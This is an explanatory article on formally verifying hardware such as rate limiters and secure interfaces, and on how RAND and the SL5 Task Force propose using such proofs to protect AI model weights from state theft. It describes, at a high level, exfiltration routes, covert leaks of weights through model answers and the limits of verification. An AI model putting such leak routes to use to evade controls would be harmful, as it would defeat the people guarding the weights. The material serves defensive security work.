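# Formal verification of hardware security components and the protection of AI model weights against state attackers

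## How a circuit is proved correct or secure

Formal verification of hardware uses mathematical proof to show that a circuit design meets its specification, an exact statement of what the design must or must never do. Testing covers only the inputs somebody tried, while a proof covers every input and internal state that the mathematical model of the circuit allows. Chip makers began using such proofs in the 1990s, mainly to catch errors in arithmetic, and researchers have since extended them to devices that guard secrets, such as chips that store cryptographic keys. The same methods now appear in plans for protecting artificial intelligence (AI) models against theft by states.

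Those plans centre on a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, at a reported cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, but a thief who copies the weights avoids that expense, according to a study of weight theft by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. The thief would need only the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its calculations, and the computing power to run it. The thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities for running trained models at Security Level 5 (SL5), a tier meant to thwart the most capable states, and proposes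 formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance.

### From specification to silicon

A chip starts as a specification, usually a document of prose, tables and diagrams. Engineers turn it into register-transfer level (RTL) code, written in a language such as Verilog. This code describes the chip's registers (small memories that hold a value from one clock tick to the next) and the logic that computes their next values. A synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, which lists the elementary gates and the wires between them. Other programs then place the gates and route the wires to produce the layout, the geometric shapes of each layer of the chip. The factory makes masks from the layout and uses them to form the transistors and wiring on silicon.

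Engineers can prove each of these steps correct except the last. They can prove that the RTL has the properties the specification requires, that the netlist behaves as the RTL does, and that the layout contains the same circuit as the netlist. The *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) cites comparing the layout with the schematic as a formal technique that hardware designers know well. The finished silicon, however, is a physical object that engineers can measure and inspect but cannot prove a theorem about. Someone at the factory can add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the chip, without invalidating any earlier proof.

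### Why testing falls short

An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A machine testing a billion pairs per second would need about 585 years to try them all. A circuit with registers is harder to test because, unlike the adder, it has memory. Its response to an input can depend on earlier inputs, so a complete test would also have to cover sequences of inputs. Untested sequences matter more for security than for ordinary reliability, because an attacker deliberately searches for the rare one that causes a failure.

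An error of this rare kind prompted wider use of formal methods in industry. In 1994 users learned that the division instruction of Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong results for about one in 9 billion values, and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million (*Intel's $475 million error*, 2024). Harrison, who wrote *Floating-point verification* at Intel, cites that cost as a reason for the company's interest in proof and adds that manufacturers often cannot patch a hardware error after sale.

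### Model checking

Consider an output rate limiter, a small chip on the only cable that leaves a data centre. Its specification allows at most B bytes to leave in each window of W clock cycles. Behind it sits the host, a computer that an attacker may control. The limiter has two registers: n counts the bytes sent so far in the current window, and t counts the cycles that have passed in it. Both start at zero. In each cycle the circuit does the following:

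1. If a byte is waiting and n < B, the byte leaves and n goes up by one. Otherwise nothing leaves.
2. The cycle counter t goes up by one. If that completes the window, t and n both return to zero.

Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of such a design for a violation of a property. A state is one assignment of values to the registers, and a transition is the change from one state to the next in one clock cycle. *A-IC3* (Zhou and Hu, 2026) defines a hardware system by its state variables V, a formula I(V) for the initial states, and a formula T(V, V′) that relates each state to its possible successors. It adds a safety property P(V), which must hold in every reachable state. For the limiter, I is "n = 0 and t = 0", T is the pair of rules above written as logic, and P is n ≤ B.

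Researchers in the United States and France independently developed model checking in the early 1980s. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), stresses two of its advantages over proofs by hand: the search is automatic, and if the property fails, the search produces a counterexample, a run of the system that ends in the violation. It calls the method's main weakness state explosion. A counter of k bits has 2ᵏ states, and k parallel processes with m states each can have mᵏ. Listing states one at a time works up to about a million states. A limiter with B = 100,000 and W = 1 billion needs 17 bits for n and 30 bits for t, which makes 2⁴⁷ combinations, or about 140 trillion.

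Modern tools therefore avoid listing states and reason about formulas. A SAT solver is a program that takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or establishes that no such values exist. Since every register consists of bits, a tool can express the behaviour of a circuit over several cycles as one formula of this kind. In bounded model checking, the tool writes down k transitions in a row and demands a violation at the end. *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) gives the query in this form, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

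I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

If the solver finds values, they give a counterexample cycle by cycle. If it finds none, no run breaks the property at step k, and the tool moves on to step k + 1. This method works very well for finding bugs but poorly for proving that there are none. For the limiter with a window of a billion cycles, the formula would need a billion copies of the circuit to reach the end of the first window.

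Induction removes the bound. It takes two steps, neither of which depends on how long the circuit runs. The base case is that every initial state satisfies the property: n starts at 0, and 0 ≤ B. In the inductive step one assumes n ≤ B in some state and shows that it still holds a cycle later. There are three cases:

- The window ends, so the new n is 0, which is at most B.
- A byte leaves and the window continues. The circuit allows this only if n < B, so n + 1 ≤ B.
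- Nothing leaves and the window continues, so n stays as it was.

Hence n ≤ B in every reachable state, after any number of cycles. This includes the last cycle of a window, when a byte can still leave only if n < B. A tool checks the inductive step with a single SAT query, which searches for a state with n ≤ B whose successor has n > B. The solver finds none, which completes the proof.

### A counterexample, and a property that resists induction

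Suppose an engineer writes the test as n ≠ B instead of n < B. If B never changes, the two versions behave alike, because n climbs from zero in steps of one and stops on reaching B. They can differ if the host is able to change B while a window is running. The requirement n ≤ B is then too strict, because if the host lowers B from 100 to 50 after 60 bytes have left, n exceeds B at once even though the limiter has worked correctly. The property should instead be "no byte leaves while n ≥ B". The original limiter satisfies it, since 60 < 50 is false and the output stops until the next window. The version with n ≠ B violates it, as this trace shows for a host with a byte waiting in every cycle and a window longer than 101 cycles.

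| Cycle | Limit B | n at start of cycle | n ≠ B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 59 | 100 | 0 to 59 | true | 60 bytes leave, as allowed |
| 60 | 50 | 60 | true | The 61st byte leaves in breach of the new limit |
| 61 to 99 | 50 | 61 to 99 | true | 39 more bytes leave |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | true | The 101st byte leaves, above the old limit too |

The count has already passed 50, so the test keeps succeeding until the window ends or the register overflows to zero. A bounded search that raises k one step at a time would report a shorter trace of the same fault, in which one byte leaves, the host sets B to 0, and a second byte leaves. Random testing could easily miss the fault, because it appears only if the host lowers the limit mid-window below the number of bytes already sent.

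The faulty circuit also illustrates the main difficulty with induction. When B is 100, the property "n never equals 105" is true, but the inductive step fails. A state with n = 104 satisfies the property, and because 104 differs from 100, the next byte brings n to 105. The circuit never reaches n = 104, but the inductive step considers every state that satisfies the property, reachable or not. One remedy, k-induction, assumes the property for k consecutive states rather than one. In this example k would have to be about W, because an idle limiter could stay at 104 for almost a whole window before the next byte came. A better remedy is to prove the stronger statement n ≤ 100, which implies that n is never 105 and passes the inductive step. Such a statement is called an inductive invariant, and most of the work in a proof by model checking goes into finding one.

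IC3, an algorithm that Aaron Bradley published in 2011, automates this search, and many leading tools build on it. *SecIC3* (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The algorithm keeps a sequence of formulas called frames, where frame i includes every state that the circuit can reach within i steps and usually many more. It looks for a state in the latest frame that violates the property or leads to a violation, then checks whether any state in the previous frame leads to it in one step. If none does, IC3 excludes the state, along with as many similar states as the same argument covers. If one does, IC3 repeats the check on that earlier state, and a chain of such states that reaches back to an initial state is a real counterexample. When two successive frames become identical, they form an inductive invariant and the proof is complete. For a seven-bit n, IC3 can express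 n ≤ 100 with four exclusions, because the numbers from 101 to 127 are exactly the bit patterns that begin with 111, 1101 or 110011, plus the single pattern 1100101.

None of this eliminates state explosion. In *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran eight IC3-based engines on 840 benchmark problems with a limit of one hour each. Their own engine performed best, solving 606. It ran out of time on most of the rest, and a timeout does not show whether a design is correct. Su and colleagues name arithmetic as a weak point because their tool splits numbers into separate bits and so loses their combined meaning.

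### Theorem proving

In theorem proving, a person builds the argument and software checks each step. The three-case proof above is a small theorem of this kind. It holds for every B and every W, whereas a SAT query covers registers of only one width. In *Formal Verification in Industry*, Harrison (2002) describes a choice between automation and expressiveness: Boolean tools run automatically but cannot state many interesting properties, while proof checkers can in principle handle any mathematical theorem but need detailed guidance even for simple ones.

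The expressive power of a theorem prover is useful for verifying division, because the standard for computer arithmetic defines the correct quotient in terms of real numbers and a model checker works only with bits. Harrison used a theorem prover called HOL Light to prove division and square-root algorithms correct for Intel's Itanium processors, and to bound the errors of several transcendental functions, such as the trigonometric functions. While formalising a published theorem about division, Intel's engineers also noticed that one of its conditions was stronger than necessary, and relaxing it let them design faster algorithms.

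Theorem proving requires skilled labour. Clarke et al. recall that in the early years of program proofs, a short program could require a long proof, and the approach did not scale to large programs. Hardware verification often combines automatic tools for the low-level logic with a theorem prover for the mathematics above it.

### Equivalence checking

Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically. Suppose the synthesis program implements the limiter's test n < B as a subtraction followed by a check of the borrow bit. The equivalence checker feeds the same inputs and register values to the RTL and the netlist, compares each pair of outputs with a gate that gives 1 if they differ, and passes the combined circuit to a SAT solver. If nothing can produce a 1, the two versions always agree. When each register in the RTL has a counterpart in the netlist, the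 checker needs to examine only the logic of a single cycle, so it can handle designs far too large for a full model check. If synthesis has moved or merged registers, they no longer match up, and the checker must search over sequences of states, as in model checking.

An equivalence check shows that two descriptions of a circuit agree, but both can contain the same mistake. The Pentium division bug has two competing explanations, and they differ on whether such a check would have caught it. The division circuit looked up each digit of the result in a table of 2,048 entries. Intel said in 1994 that a script error had dropped five of them. *Intel's $475 million error* reconstructs the table from the transistors of a faulty chip under a microscope and concludes that 16 entries were missing, five of them harmful, because of a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. If Intel was right,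 comparing the finished circuit with the intended table would have exposed the fault. If the reconstruction is right, the circuit matched its definition, and only a proof that it divided correctly would have caught the error.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

The limiter with the test n < B obeys its specification that at most B bytes leave in each window. However, more than B bytes can leave in W consecutive cycles if those cycles span two windows. Let B = 100 and W = 1,000. The host stays silent until cycle 900, sends 100 bytes in cycles 900 to 999, and then, because the counter has returned to zero, sends another 100 in cycles 1,000 to 1,099. That makes 200 bytes in 200 cycles. In general, with one byte per cycle and B ≤ W/2, the host can send 2B bytes within W consecutive cycles, but no more, because W consecutive cycles overlap at most two windows.

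The proof of n ≤ B is correct, but it bounds only the count within one window, and the burst spans two. A designer who wants the stronger guarantee has to specify it and change the circuit, for instance by requiring a gap of W/B cycles between one byte and the next (if B divides W).

How much the difference matters depends on what the limiter protects. With a 1 GHz clock, a one-second window and a limit of 100,000 bytes per window, data can leave at 100 kB per second. At that rate, a 1 TB file, a plausible size given RAND's remark that frontier models reach terabytes, would take about 116 days to leave. On an unrestricted line of 10 gigabits per second, it would take under 14 minutes. A double burst at one window boundary saves the thief at most one second of the 116 days. The cap gives defenders time to notice the theft of a large file, but it doesn't protect a 32-byte cryptographic key,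 with or without the flaw.

### Non-interference

A limiter restricts how much leaves. For other parts of a secure system the requirement is that nothing about a secret should leave at all, and the usual formal statement of this is non-interference: changing the secret changes nothing that an outside observer can see. Let p be a sequence of public inputs, let s and s′ be two sequences of secret inputs, and let outᵢ(p, s) be the public output in cycle i when the circuit starts from its initial state and receives p and s. The circuit has non-interference if, for all p, s and s′ and for every cycle i,

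outᵢ(p, s) = outᵢ(p, s′).

In other words, two copies of the circuit that receive equal public inputs and different secrets must give equal public outputs in every cycle.

The definition compares two runs because one run cannot show whether the output depends on the secret. If a circuit outputs a 1 in cycle 7, that run alone doesn't show whether another secret would have produced a 0. A single run can violate a property like n ≤ B, which researchers call a trace property. Non-interference is a hyperproperty, a statement about sets of runs. *AKER* (2021), a paper on access control inside chips, notes that such properties are harder to verify.

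Tools reduce the problem to ordinary model checking by duplicating the circuit, which is called self-composition. The two copies share their public inputs but have separate secret inputs, and the model checker checks that their outputs are always equal. For the limiter, the secret could be the values of the bytes that pass through, the public input could be the signal that a byte is waiting, and the public output could be the signal that a byte leaves. The inductive invariant is that both copies hold the same n and the same t. The value of a byte does not affect when the circuit sends it, so if the registers are equal in one cycle, they are equal in the next, and the two output signals stay equal. This proves that the limiter adds no leak of its own. A hostile host could still encode a secret in the timing of the bytes it presents, because that timing counts as public input.

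A standard IC3 tool needs many steps to prove invariants of this form. To show that two 17-bit registers are equal, it has to exclude at least 34 combinations of values, two for each bit. Tan and colleagues added a bit for each pair of registers that records whether the two differ, so the tool can prove them equal with a single exclusion. They also used the symmetry of the two copies to derive a second exclusion from each one the tool found. In tests on ten open-source designs, eight proofs succeeded, and the changes made those 2 to 49 times faster.

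The results also show that a circuit's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The property checked was that secret data should not affect when an operation finishes, which rules out one kind of timing leak. For the Rocket processor core, the doubled circuit had about 124,000 gates, and the unmodified tools needed four to six seconds. For a floating-point multiplier with only about 18,000 gates in its doubled form, no tool finished within the hour under any setting, and the best attempt covered only the first 15 cycles.

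The alternative to duplication is to track labels on data, also called taint tracking. The tool gives each wire and register a label that shows whether it is secret or may depend on a secret, and propagates the labels through the logic. If no public output is ever labelled secret, non-interference holds. A public output can be labelled secret even when non-interference holds, because the rules are conservative. For example, the exclusive-or of a secret bit with itself is always 0, but a simple rule labels the result secret. Someone then has to investigate the false alarm. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021), an analysis of a flaw in a commercial chip, also describes accurate labelling of every signal as laborious and error-prone. Label tracking does not always amount to a proof. *AKER* generated 316 security properties for its access-control design, 164 of them about information flow, but checked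 them in simulation, which covers only the runs simulated.

No useful AI system can have non-interference between a model's weights and its answers, because the answers depend on the weights. Engineers can still require non-interference of components whose behavior should not depend on the weights, such as the control logic around a memory. They have to restrict the remaining output by other means, such as a rate limiter.

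### What every hardware proof assumes

Each proof rests on a specification, a model of the circuit, an environment and a tool, and it cannot vouch for any of them.

The specification may require the wrong thing, as the burst across two windows shows, and this has happened in real products. *The Unpatchable Silicon* describes a flaw in the encryption that protects configuration files for a widely used family of reprogrammable chips. The flaw was already visible in the manufacturer's documentation, so a proof that the design matched the documentation would not have shown that the encryption was secure.

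An RTL model represents a wire as a 0 or a 1 that changes on the tick of a clock, and leaves out that a real wire also draws current, warms up and radiates. A proof over the RTL therefore cannot exclude a leak through power use unless somebody adds power use to the model, which the NSF workshop's report describes as feasible. Proofs also depend on other proofs. *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic*, a set of slides on the Itanium work, includes the comment "Proving my assumptions is someone else's job" and gives the example of a sine function, whose proof depends on a correct multiply-add instruction, which in turn depends on the gates below.

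The environment is everything the proof assumes about the inputs. The test n ≠ B is safe if the limit never changes but unsafe if the host can lower it. A host that can reset the limiter gets a new allowance with each reset, even though n ≤ B always holds. If an attacker can double the clock speed, a window of W cycles lasts half as long and the cap in bytes per second doubles. Published proofs also depend on such assumptions. All ten designs in Tan and colleagues' study violate its timing property when inputs are unrestricted, and the proofs hold only under constraints, such as a ban on branch instructions for one processor.

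The tool may itself contain bugs, but this is where engineers can most reduce the trust they need, because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) describes the two kinds of evidence that an IC3 tool can return. A counterexample is a list of inputs that anyone can replay on the design. An inductive invariant is a formula, and a separate program can confirm that the initial states satisfy it, that every transition preserves it and that it implies the property. Su and colleagues passed all their tool's results through such an independent checker. HOL Light similarly builds every theorem from a small set of basic rules, so only the code for those rules has to be right. However, a checker only works on the formula it receives. If the program that translated the Verilog into that formula made a mistake, the proof may not hold for the actual design.

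## Why verified hardware is asked for at Security Level 5

Proving a circuit correct takes skilled labour, and some attempts time out, so an organisation needs a good reason to require it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends formal verification of hardware only at the highest of its five security levels, where the expected attackers are the most capable states. Two later documents apply that level to facilities. A draft standard from March 2026 does not require hardware proofs, but RAND's design from August 2026 relies on them.

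### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government information security specialists and senior security staff at leading AI companies. With their help, it listed 38 ways to steal weights, from software exploits to bribery and armed break-ins. It also sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources and skill behind an operation. Each security level describes the protection a system needs against the matching class and includes every measure from the levels below.

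| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, a log of who accessed them | No number set |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops | No number set |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Staff can use the weights only through interfaces that hinder copying | 2 |
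| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading state groups, some of which can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on output, simple dedicated hardware at every external connection | 4 |
| SL5 | OC5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Complete network isolation, formal verification of key hardware | 8 |

RAND says a system at any of the lower levels can "likely" thwart the attackers it is meant to stop, but it makes a weaker claim for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

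RAND first assigned each measure to a security level by identifying the weakest class of attacker able to carry out the attack that the measure counters, then adjusted the assignments in several rounds with the experts. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so only an organisation that expects state attackers needs to defend against them. RAND describes the levels as benchmarks for judging how much security a set of measures is likely to provide, and warns against treating them as a compliance standard.

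### What the measure covers

RAND lists "Formal hardware verification of key components" under weight storage. The full entry, one sentence in the report's Appendix B, requires hardware components that are critical to the security of the weights to "have their correctness formally verified". RAND's examples of these components are "all the above", the interface that SL4 places around the stored weights, or whatever alternatives suit the organisation.

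"All the above" refers to the preceding entries on weight storage, which describe these protections:

- An isolated network holds the weights. Data can leave only rarely, after several people have approved the transfer, on encrypted media that hold at most a hundredth of the weights.
- As an alternative, a device modelled on a hardware security module (HSM), which normally guards cryptographic keys, keeps the weights inside and offers only inference and fine-tuning. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.
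- Hardware on external connections adds noise and time delays to disrupt side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use and similar effects.

The SL4 interface is specialised hardware through which every connection to the outside world must pass. It cannot run arbitrary code, has few features, and accepts only requests for inference or, where necessary, training. RAND suggests building it as a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a reconfigurable circuit, or as an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), whose circuit is fixed at the factory.

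These components differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The interface could be only slightly more complicated than the rate limiter described earlier, which a model checker can verify. A device that runs the model needs many multipliers, and Tan and colleagues could not complete a timing proof for even one. Verifying "all the above", taken literally, is therefore far more work than verifying the interface alone.

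The word "correctness" is even less specific, because RAND names no property to prove. An organisation could claim to satisfy the entry with an equivalence check, which does not show whether the design leaks the weights. Proofs of specific properties would be more useful, for example that the interface never sends more than its quota, or that no sequence of commands makes the device output a weight.

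Several other SL5 measures address conditions that a hardware proof has to assume. Armed guards, supervised access and frequent inspections of devices for drill holes and replaced cables make it harder to reach a chip except through its intended ports. Side-channel defences address leaks that the RTL does not model. RAND restricts hardware to parts that the organisation develops itself or that a highly reliable source, such as the national security community, has vetted and recommended, which reduces the risk of an altered chip. Another measure, constant inference time, is a property that engineers could try to prove, since it requires that a computation's running time not depend on the values of the weights.

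The numerical limits also show why RAND combines measures. At SL5, at most 50 GB may leave the isolated network each month, so a 1 TB model would take 20 months to leak at the full rate. However, RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief needs a tenth of the file or less, because compressed copies of a model still perform well and part of the model may be enough. The theft would then take two months or less, and the people who approve each transfer would have to notice it within that time.

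### Eight layers and the parts they share

RAND calls a security layer independent if defenders believe it would hold even if every other layer failed. It requires eight such layers because it expects OC5 attackers to keep finding ways through individual ones. A simple calculation shows where a hardware proof could help.

Suppose an attacker has a chance p of breaking each layer, and the layers fail independently. The chance of breaking all eight is p⁸, which for p = 1/2 is about 0.4 percent. Now suppose that every layer depends on one shared part, such as the chip that checks the code each device runs, and that the attacker has a chance c of defeating this part and with it all eight layers. The total chance becomes

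c + (1 − c) × p⁸.

With c = 5 percent and p = 1/2, this is about 5.4 percent. Adding eight more layers would lower it only to 5.0 percent, while reducing c to 1 percent with the original eight layers would lower it to 1.4 percent. These numbers are invented. RAND's definition of independence is meant to exclude such shared parts, but real systems often have them because different devices may use the same chip or signing key. A shared part that defenders cannot eliminate is the natural candidate for a formal proof.

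### The argument for proof

RAND's entry on formal verification gives no reason for the measure. Much of a reason can be assembled from its descriptions of SL4 and SL5, and the rest follows from the nature of chips and proofs:

1. The most capable states know of flaws that defenders do not. RAND states this directly.
2. Defenders therefore cannot rely on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and must build the protection into dedicated hardware. RAND states this at SL4, and SL5 inherits it.
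3. Engineers can seldom repair a flaw in a finished chip. This is a reconstruction, although Harrison made the same point about Intel's processors.
4. A few small parts can carry the guarantee. RAND comes close to this when it asks for interfaces with very few features.
5. A proof covers every case in its model. This is a general fact about formal verification that RAND does not invoke.

If all five hold, engineers should prove those few parts correct before sending the design to the factory. Each of the five needs some qualification.

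There is good evidence that secret flaws exist, but their number is disputed. RAND cites OpenSSL, the software that much of the internet uses for encrypted connections. Its developers reported 21 high-severity vulnerabilities in nine years, even though many people examine the code. Attackers have often found such flaws years before anyone reported them, and RAND infers that capable attackers hold several unreported ones at any time. But its experts disagreed sharply about how feasible it is to keep a large supply of them. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so much of the evidence is unavailable to the public. The argument for verified hardware depends little on the total, however, because an attacker needs only one unknown flaw in the right place.

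This also suggests why RAND asks for proofs at SL5 and only for audits of hardware source code at SL4. At OC4, a state spreads its effort among many operations. An OC5 operation has a dedicated team that can tailor its research to one organisation and could spend years studying a single interface chip. Auditors find the mistakes they think to look for, and an attacking team with more time may think of others.

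Moving protection into dedicated hardware removes a large body of code that could contain flaws, and it stops an attacker from loading their own program. Hardware can still have design mistakes, as the Pentium's division circuit did, and a complicated security chip would only move the problem from software to hardware. RAND's call for hardware therefore makes sense only for simple circuits, which are also the easiest to verify.

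ASICs are hard to repair, but FPGAs seem easier, since engineers can load a corrected design into an FPGA already in use. An attacker could also try to load a design this way, so the chip has to protect the loading process. *The Unpatchable Silicon* describes a flaw in this protection. Defenders who use an FPGA can therefore correct their own mistakes, but they depend on a protection mechanism that somebody else designed and that they cannot repair.

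Where the defenders draw the boundary determines whether a few small parts can provide the guarantee. If a small interface chip is the only way out of the protected setup, a limit proved for that chip holds even when an attacker controls everything behind it. This assumes that there is no other way out, which a proof about the chip cannot establish. The HSM-like device for AI models is harder to call small because it has to run and fine-tune a large model at a useful speed. RAND also lists unresolved questions about how such devices would synchronise weights during training and how to prevent a thief from extracting the weights through the model's outputs.

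An attacker can still use methods that the proof does not model, such as measuring the chip's power consumption or altering the chip at the factory. But forcing an attacker to use these methods helps the defender. A design flaw exists in every copy of a chip, and an attacker may be able to exploit it remotely and repeatedly. Attacks on the physical chip usually require access to the building or the supply chain, where guards and inspections may detect them.

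The argument for formal verification is strongest for a small, fixed circuit at a boundary that the weights must cross. It is much weaker for an entire accelerator, and it does not support replacing the surrounding security measures with a proof.

### Attackers who avoid the hardware

A state that cannot break a verified chip can bribe an engineer or infiltrate a supplier instead. This is a serious objection to spending years on proofs. A partial answer in RAND's report is that different categories of attack can be independent routes to the weights, and more investment against one does not make up for a gap in another. For example, if a second copy of the weights is poorly protected, a thief can take it however well the first is protected.

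The possibility of bribery is no reason to neglect hardware, because vetting staff well does not make up for a flawed interface. But even a perfect interface adds little protection while attackers have an easier way in. RAND therefore advises organisations to implement one level well before they start on the next. It makes an exception for organisations that need to reach several levels within a few years, which may have to begin early on measures with long lead times. Designing and formally verifying a chip is plausibly one of these measures.

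Verified hardware also offers some direct protection against insiders. If a device has no command that outputs the weights, neither a fully authorised employee nor a spy who has stolen that employee's password can issue one. RAND gives this as an advantage of the HSM-like device, from which no individual or group could obtain the weights except through limited, predetermined interactions. The insider threat then shifts to the people who design the device and those who load the weights into it.

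Suppliers present a harder problem, because a proof about a design does not cover a substituted chip. A government can also compel companies in its own territory. RAND assumes the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret, but notes that companies will have a significantly harder time where the local intelligence services have a history of using state power against organisations in their own country. Protecting the weights also does not protect the knowledge of how to produce them. In a later report that applies the same five classes of attacker to algorithmic insights, RAND describes the ways to steal them as broad and centred on people.

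### How far the experts agreed

The experts whom RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including the most capable states, which would make formal verification of hardware unnecessary for this purpose. Others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation, which would make verification futile. It is hard to tell from public evidence who is right, because successful operations of this kind tend to stay secret.

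The experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which contribute most, so the inclusion of formal verification in the list does not show how much weight they gave it. They did overwhelmingly support confidential computing, which runs code in a hardware-isolated environment that the host cannot read.

Experts disagreed sharply about limits on output. Some considered them an extremely useful defence with little effect on legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to such use. The size of the limit helps to explain the disagreement. At SL4, RAND suggests capping output per year at 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a 1 TB model this is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kB per second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that allows about 400 tokens per second across all users. A small research group might not notice such a limit, but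 a public service with millions of customers could not operate under it.

A newer survey gives only indirect evidence about hardware proofs. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to rank areas of work by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth, and formal verification of security properties ninth. The formal verification item covers provable mechanisms for preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions, such as exfiltrating data without authorisation, and is not specific to hardware. One author co-founded a company that monitors AI agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendation on formal verification matches that company's products.

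### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its contributors include security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI, although the group notes that being listed does not imply endorsement. The first version of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips.

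In their threat model, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. The operation lasts for years, has a budget of up to $1 billion, and can use infrastructure and access that its state has developed over decades. The main use case is a company whose models are close to automating AI research. At that stage, they argue, more of a model's value comes from internal research than from serving customers, which makes strict limits on outside connections easier to accept.

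The design places all work on a network with no external connections. The network contains smaller isolated zones called Weight Enclaves, which hold every system that needs direct access to the protected weights, including training and inference systems. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may program interactively there. Researchers and AI models can run less thoroughly reviewed experiments on the rest of the network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

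Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues treat this cap as the last line of defence, because it limits a theft even if the theft goes undetected. The cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave, and the group has not yet decided on a threshold. To stay below the cap, an organisation can process results inside the enclave and send out only what others need, for example by removing the reasoning text a model generates before its answer. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. This may rule out training one model across several sites, which the group calls an open problem.

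The accelerators, the chips that perform the model's arithmetic, must protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer that hosts them. The draft requires several features:

- a root of trust, which is a small block that holds the chip's identity keys and supports attestation, a signed statement of what the chip is running
- memory isolation that the accelerator controls itself and that the host cannot override
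- encryption of all data that passes between accelerators
- protection against physical tampering wherever data exists in unencrypted form
- a check of the signature on all code before it runs

Signatures alone do not stop what the group calls a composition attack, in which a hostile host combines individually approved operations to extract data. One suggested remedy is to allow only larger blocks of code that have been verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. The draft does not specify what kind of verification, and the requirement applies to software running on the chip, not to the chip itself.

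Thiergart and colleagues require an organisation to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host cannot read isolated memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests can reveal a missing or broken feature, but they are much less likely to reveal a design flaw that appears only after a rare sequence of events. Testing more chips does not help, because every chip of the same design has the same flaw. Sample size does matter if an attacker has altered only some of the chips. If one chip in 100 has been altered, a random sample of 50 includes an altered one with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent, and the tests would still have to detect the alteration.

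Version 0.1 of the standard contains no control that requires a formal proof of hardware. The standard supplements SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One control in that catalogue, SA-17, requires developers to produce a design specification and a security architecture. Its optional enhancements include SA-17(1), which requires a formal policy model, a mathematical statement of the security rules. Another, SA-17(3), requires formal correspondence, which includes a proof, as far as feasible, that a formal top-level specification is consistent with that model. Thiergart and colleagues adopt the basic control but neither enhancement. Their added guidance for SA-17 covers the supply chain and the choice of components.

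The draft covers only some of the controls that SL5 will need, and later versions will add more, so the omission is not a rejection. The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on June 4, is still version 0.1 and lists 43 controls, as many as the March text. But the Task Force warns that security features take years to develop and that chip makers must include them before they finalise a design for manufacture. The same deadline applies to a proof, since a flaw found later will already be in the silicon. If a requirement for proofs arrives in a much later version, it may come too late for the chips of 2028.

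### RAND's design for inference data centres

RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centres, which only run trained models, depends on formal methods. It divides each facility into strictly separated partitions, called realms, and connects them with data diodes, devices whose physical construction lets data pass in only one direction. The realms exchange messages using formally verified protocols. The design is meant to protect the weights, the algorithms and the users' data from theft and manipulation.

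A simplified version of such a facility could have three realms. An intake realm receives users' questions, checks their format and sends them through a diode to a model realm, which holds the weights. The model realm computes an answer and sends it through a second diode to a release realm, which delivers it to the user. An attacker who takes over the intake realm learns nothing about the weights from its connection to the model realm, because the diode only lets data flow toward the model realm.

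The system still has to send out answers, which depend on the weights. An attacker who gains control of the model realm could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, and the diode would let them pass because they travel in the permitted direction. The release realm therefore needs a limit on how much it sends. Other circuits have to enforce that limit and control the content, because a diode controls only the direction of the flow.

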